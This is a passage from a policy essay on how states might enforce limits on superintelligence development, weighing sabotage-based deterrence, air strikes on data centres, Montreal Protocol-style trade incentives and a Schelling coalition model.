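Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, on most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. An unstated threshold works less well for AI research than for cyberattacks. A government can simply avoid attacking a power grid, but AI companies want to go as far as they safely can and may cross the threshold without noticing.

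The other main doubt is how much sabotage achieves. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The MIRI essay reports that in war games the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but didn't stop them.

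A team led by RAND's Iskander Rehman raises an objection similar to Iklé's. A country loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or continues and gets sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a country which does so anyway reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but a less convincing one for using it to deter a government that thinks permanent dominance is within reach.

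Threatening more than the project would deter more, but would also bring the two countries closer to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, perhaps rightly, that the race creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts their plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage could arise by default, though their stability is very uncertain.

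The MIRI essay would move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Spies and satellites can observe these more easily than a model's abilities, and states would have more time to respond. But a state would then be threatening to attack something still fairly harmless, so it would want the other side to agree beforehand on where the line is, which would bring the two countries close to having a treaty.

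### Military force

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that the members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, partly because of the heat they give off, so an air force could probably destroy one, but this might not end the country's AI programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret nuclear effort, which inspectors later missed, and copies of an AI model are much easier to hide than a reactor.

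A threat to bomb a data centre may still be believable against a country without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector. An air strike on China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be believable only if the leader making it feared the data centre more than that war and the other side knew this.

### Making membership attractive

Most of these responses are even harder to use against a holdout, which hasn't broken any promise. The Montreal Protocol used a gentler method. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could prove it was following the rules got the same treatment as a member. In 1990 the members also agreed to a fund that would pay for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.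 China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every country joined.

Schelling's model shows why trade restrictions can have such a large effect. In the earlier example with ten states, each member of a coalition of m states gets m − 3 and each holdout gets m, so holdouts always do better. Suppose every member refuses to trade with holdouts, and each refusal lowers a holdout's payoff by half a point without affecting the members' payoffs. A holdout then gets only m/2. With five members, it gets 2.5 but would get 3 by joining. With nine, it gets 4.5 but would get 7. Once five states have joined, every holdout does better by joining too, and no member gains by leaving.

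The remaining problem is getting enough states to join. A state can make its participation conditional on enough others joining, so that it never risks restraining itself alone. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI agreement could require ratification by the United States, China, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

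Requiring certain countries to join before a treaty takes effect is most useful in a stag hunt, where each government would be cautious if it could be sure the other would be too. The requirement doesn't prevent cheating later, and if it is too demanding, the treaty doesn't take effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

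The natural AI counterpart to the Montreal restrictions is a rule that members sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the limits. Scher and colleagues would also offer incentives, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Access to good models would be valuable to a country that can't build its own, but it would have to be reliable. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models because of an order from the US Commerce Department, and restored it on 1 July, as the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports. A government that had given up its own AI programme for such access would want better guarantees, perhaps a copy of the model running in its own data centres.

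The comparison with CFCs is limited because companies soon had substitutes for the banned gases, and no country expected to dominate the world by producing CFCs. Money from a shared fund or access to foreign models won't persuade a government to join if it expects superintelligence to bring it permanent power.

### Small states, criminals and great powers

If the United States and China agreed, they could keep most other countries from becoming serious competitors, because few could build a frontier data centre without chips or equipment from those two or their partners. Scher and colleagues think that such a coalition could bring in the other potential developers or suppress their projects. Under their proposal, the coalition would start with export controls, then use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project only if all those failed.

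A country could still get around the controls through small states. The Atlantic Council notes that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal because the controls on AI did not cover subsidiaries. An agreement would have to require tracing chips and services to their actual users.

A criminal group has no trade to sanction and no use for a security guarantee, so the only options are to keep dangerous tools away from it and to arrest its members. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, and developers can protect their models from theft. These measures all need the cooperation of the governments where the companies and the criminals are, so even rivals that can't agree to limit themselves might cooperate against criminals.

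The United States and China can't deny each other chips in the same way. China makes some of its own chips, and it could do even less to cut off the United States than the United States could do to cut it off, although it can retaliate through trade. Neither country would let foreign police arrest its engineers.

### If nobody can punish a great power

A sceptic can therefore argue that the United States would hesitate to use any response severe enough to stop China. Iklé was pessimistic about the Soviet Union for similar reasons, and the American record since then gives little cause for more confidence.

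If this is right, the only workable agreements are those that both sides prefer to keep. The penalty for cheating is then losing the agreement. The partial test ban worked more or less this way, since each side could have resumed testing in the atmosphere but did not want the other to do the same. For AI, both governments would have to think that an open race is worse for them than mutual restraint, and each would need enough verification to be confident that the other is still complying.

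Governments can make such agreements more likely without threatening anyone, by reducing what a cheater could gain. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should become resilient enough that a rival could not gain an overwhelming advantage from AGI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If computer networks and nuclear forces were better protected, countries would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to break an agreement to come first. These protections would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

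This leaves no way to hold a great power to a limit it doesn't want. If either government sees little danger in superintelligence, it might keep an agreement to report accidents or help catch criminals, but probably not one that stops its best developers. A government that is worried today could also be replaced by one that isn't. Without credible penalties, the agreement would then depend on how quickly the other side could notice the change and resume development.
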